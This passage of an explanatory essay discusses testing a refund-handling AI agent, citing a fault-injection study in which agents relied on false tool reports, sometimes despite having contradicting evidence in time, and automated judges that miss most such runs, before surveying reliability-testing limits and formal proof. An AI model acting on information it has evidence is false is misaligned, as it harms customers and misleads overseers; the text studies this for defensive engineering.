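Agents relied on the false report in 101 runs. Evidence appeared at some point in 44 of these, but it came before the agent first used the report in only 17. In the other 84, the agent hadn't seen any evidence when it acted, so those runs shouldn't be counted as cases of ignoring it. Overall, agents had the evidence in time in 57 runs and relied on the false report anyway in 17 of them, or 30 percent.

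If an agent never rereads the reservation, ordinary software can reread it and give the agent the result, but if the agent rereads it and carries on regardless, the software has to stop the agent. The first problem depends on the agent's surroundings. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which agents did so fell from 61 out of 115 to 18, and the number in which they relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

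Agents can also miss a contradiction within a tool's reply. Another fault moved the return date of a round trip so that it conflicted with the outbound flight. The reply contained both dates, but the agents relied on the false one in all 149 runs.

The timing of the evidence also affects what counts as recovery. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the evidence came in time but the agent relied on the report anyway, it still endorsed the report at the end. A test that scored only the final message would rate the first group higher, although those agents had also acted on false information. He et al. distinguish between preventing an error, correcting a belief and repairing the damage. A refund agent that admits it paid the wrong customer has corrected its belief but has not recovered the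 money.

The researchers also tested whether automated judges could find the runs in which agents relied on false information. One of the better judges found 82 percent of them overall but only 9 percent of those in which the evidence never appeared. If a judge detects a share *s* of unsafe runs, the tester must divide the upper limit on the rate of unsafe runs by *s*. If the judge flags none of 300 runs, the limit is 1.2 percent when *s* is 82 percent and 11 percent when *s* is 9 percent. The refund tester can avoid most of this uncertainty by counting payments in the simulator's list.

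### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Some systems need to be far safer than a refund pipeline. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini show that this is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

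Testing can't show that software has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, according to Butler and Finelli in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such software would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait about 114 years.

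Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, by asking what a tester can infer from software that hasn't failed. If the software has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, and the tester had no earlier reason to trust or distrust it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

*R* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. A tester would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before the software had a 50 percent chance of running another billion.

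Repairing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because testing tends to find the common faults first and leave the rare ones. In tests of one command-and-control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

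Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 16 days. They consider this optimistic, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone also has to check the answers. The refund pipeline's outage response is still closer to this exception than to flight control, because the shop needs it only 12 times a year and has a much less demanding target. The exception doesn't apply to a robotaxi's driving software, which makes decisions many times a second.

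Computers have become much faster since these papers appeared, and Littlewood and Strigini agree in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation. More of the doubt then concerns whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is correct. They also reject the fixed limits that other writers have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

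### What design and proof can add

Engineers can also draw on evidence from a system's design. Littlewood and Strigini give as examples a simple design and one that makes only small changes to a design that has already worked well. Neither kind of evidence helps much with a large language model, but both can help with the code between the model and the payment service.

That code may also be small enough for a formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program has a stated property. For the refund pipeline, a proof could show that the code never calls the payment service without a valid "allow" or a supervisor's approval. It would cover every possible timing, including the brief gap between "allow" and payment.

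Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of the system, which may differ from the real one. If the shop's engineers leave a second route to the payment service out of the description, money could still leave by that route even if the proof about the first is correct. Fault injection complements proof because it tests the real pipeline, including connections that the description left out.

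Simple checkers are also less certain to help than engineers often assume. Popov and Strigini note that many people trust a checker because it is simpler than the program it checks and does a different job, which makes shared mistakes seem unlikely. People had similar expectations of independently written versions of a program, but those versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that a piece of software has no faults at all. Suppose the agent proposes a forbidden refund in 1 percent of cases, and the shop's engineers see a 1 in 1,000 chance that the check contains any flaw that could let one through. If the agent's mistakes are no more likely when the check is flawed, the chance of a forbidden payment is at most:

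0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

It would take about 300,000 clean runs to support that figure by testing alone. The 1 in 1,000 is the weak point because it is a judgement. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such data, engineers have little basis for choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50.

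Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, but in their 1993 paper Littlewood and Strigini expected no dramatic improvement for the most demanding reliability targets. In their example, a system should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. With just 1,000 hours of testing, engineers can conclude that it meets this target only if they essentially believed so before testing.

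A proof about the payment code holds whatever the agent proposes, so unlike the result of the 300 test runs, it remains valid when the shop updates its model.
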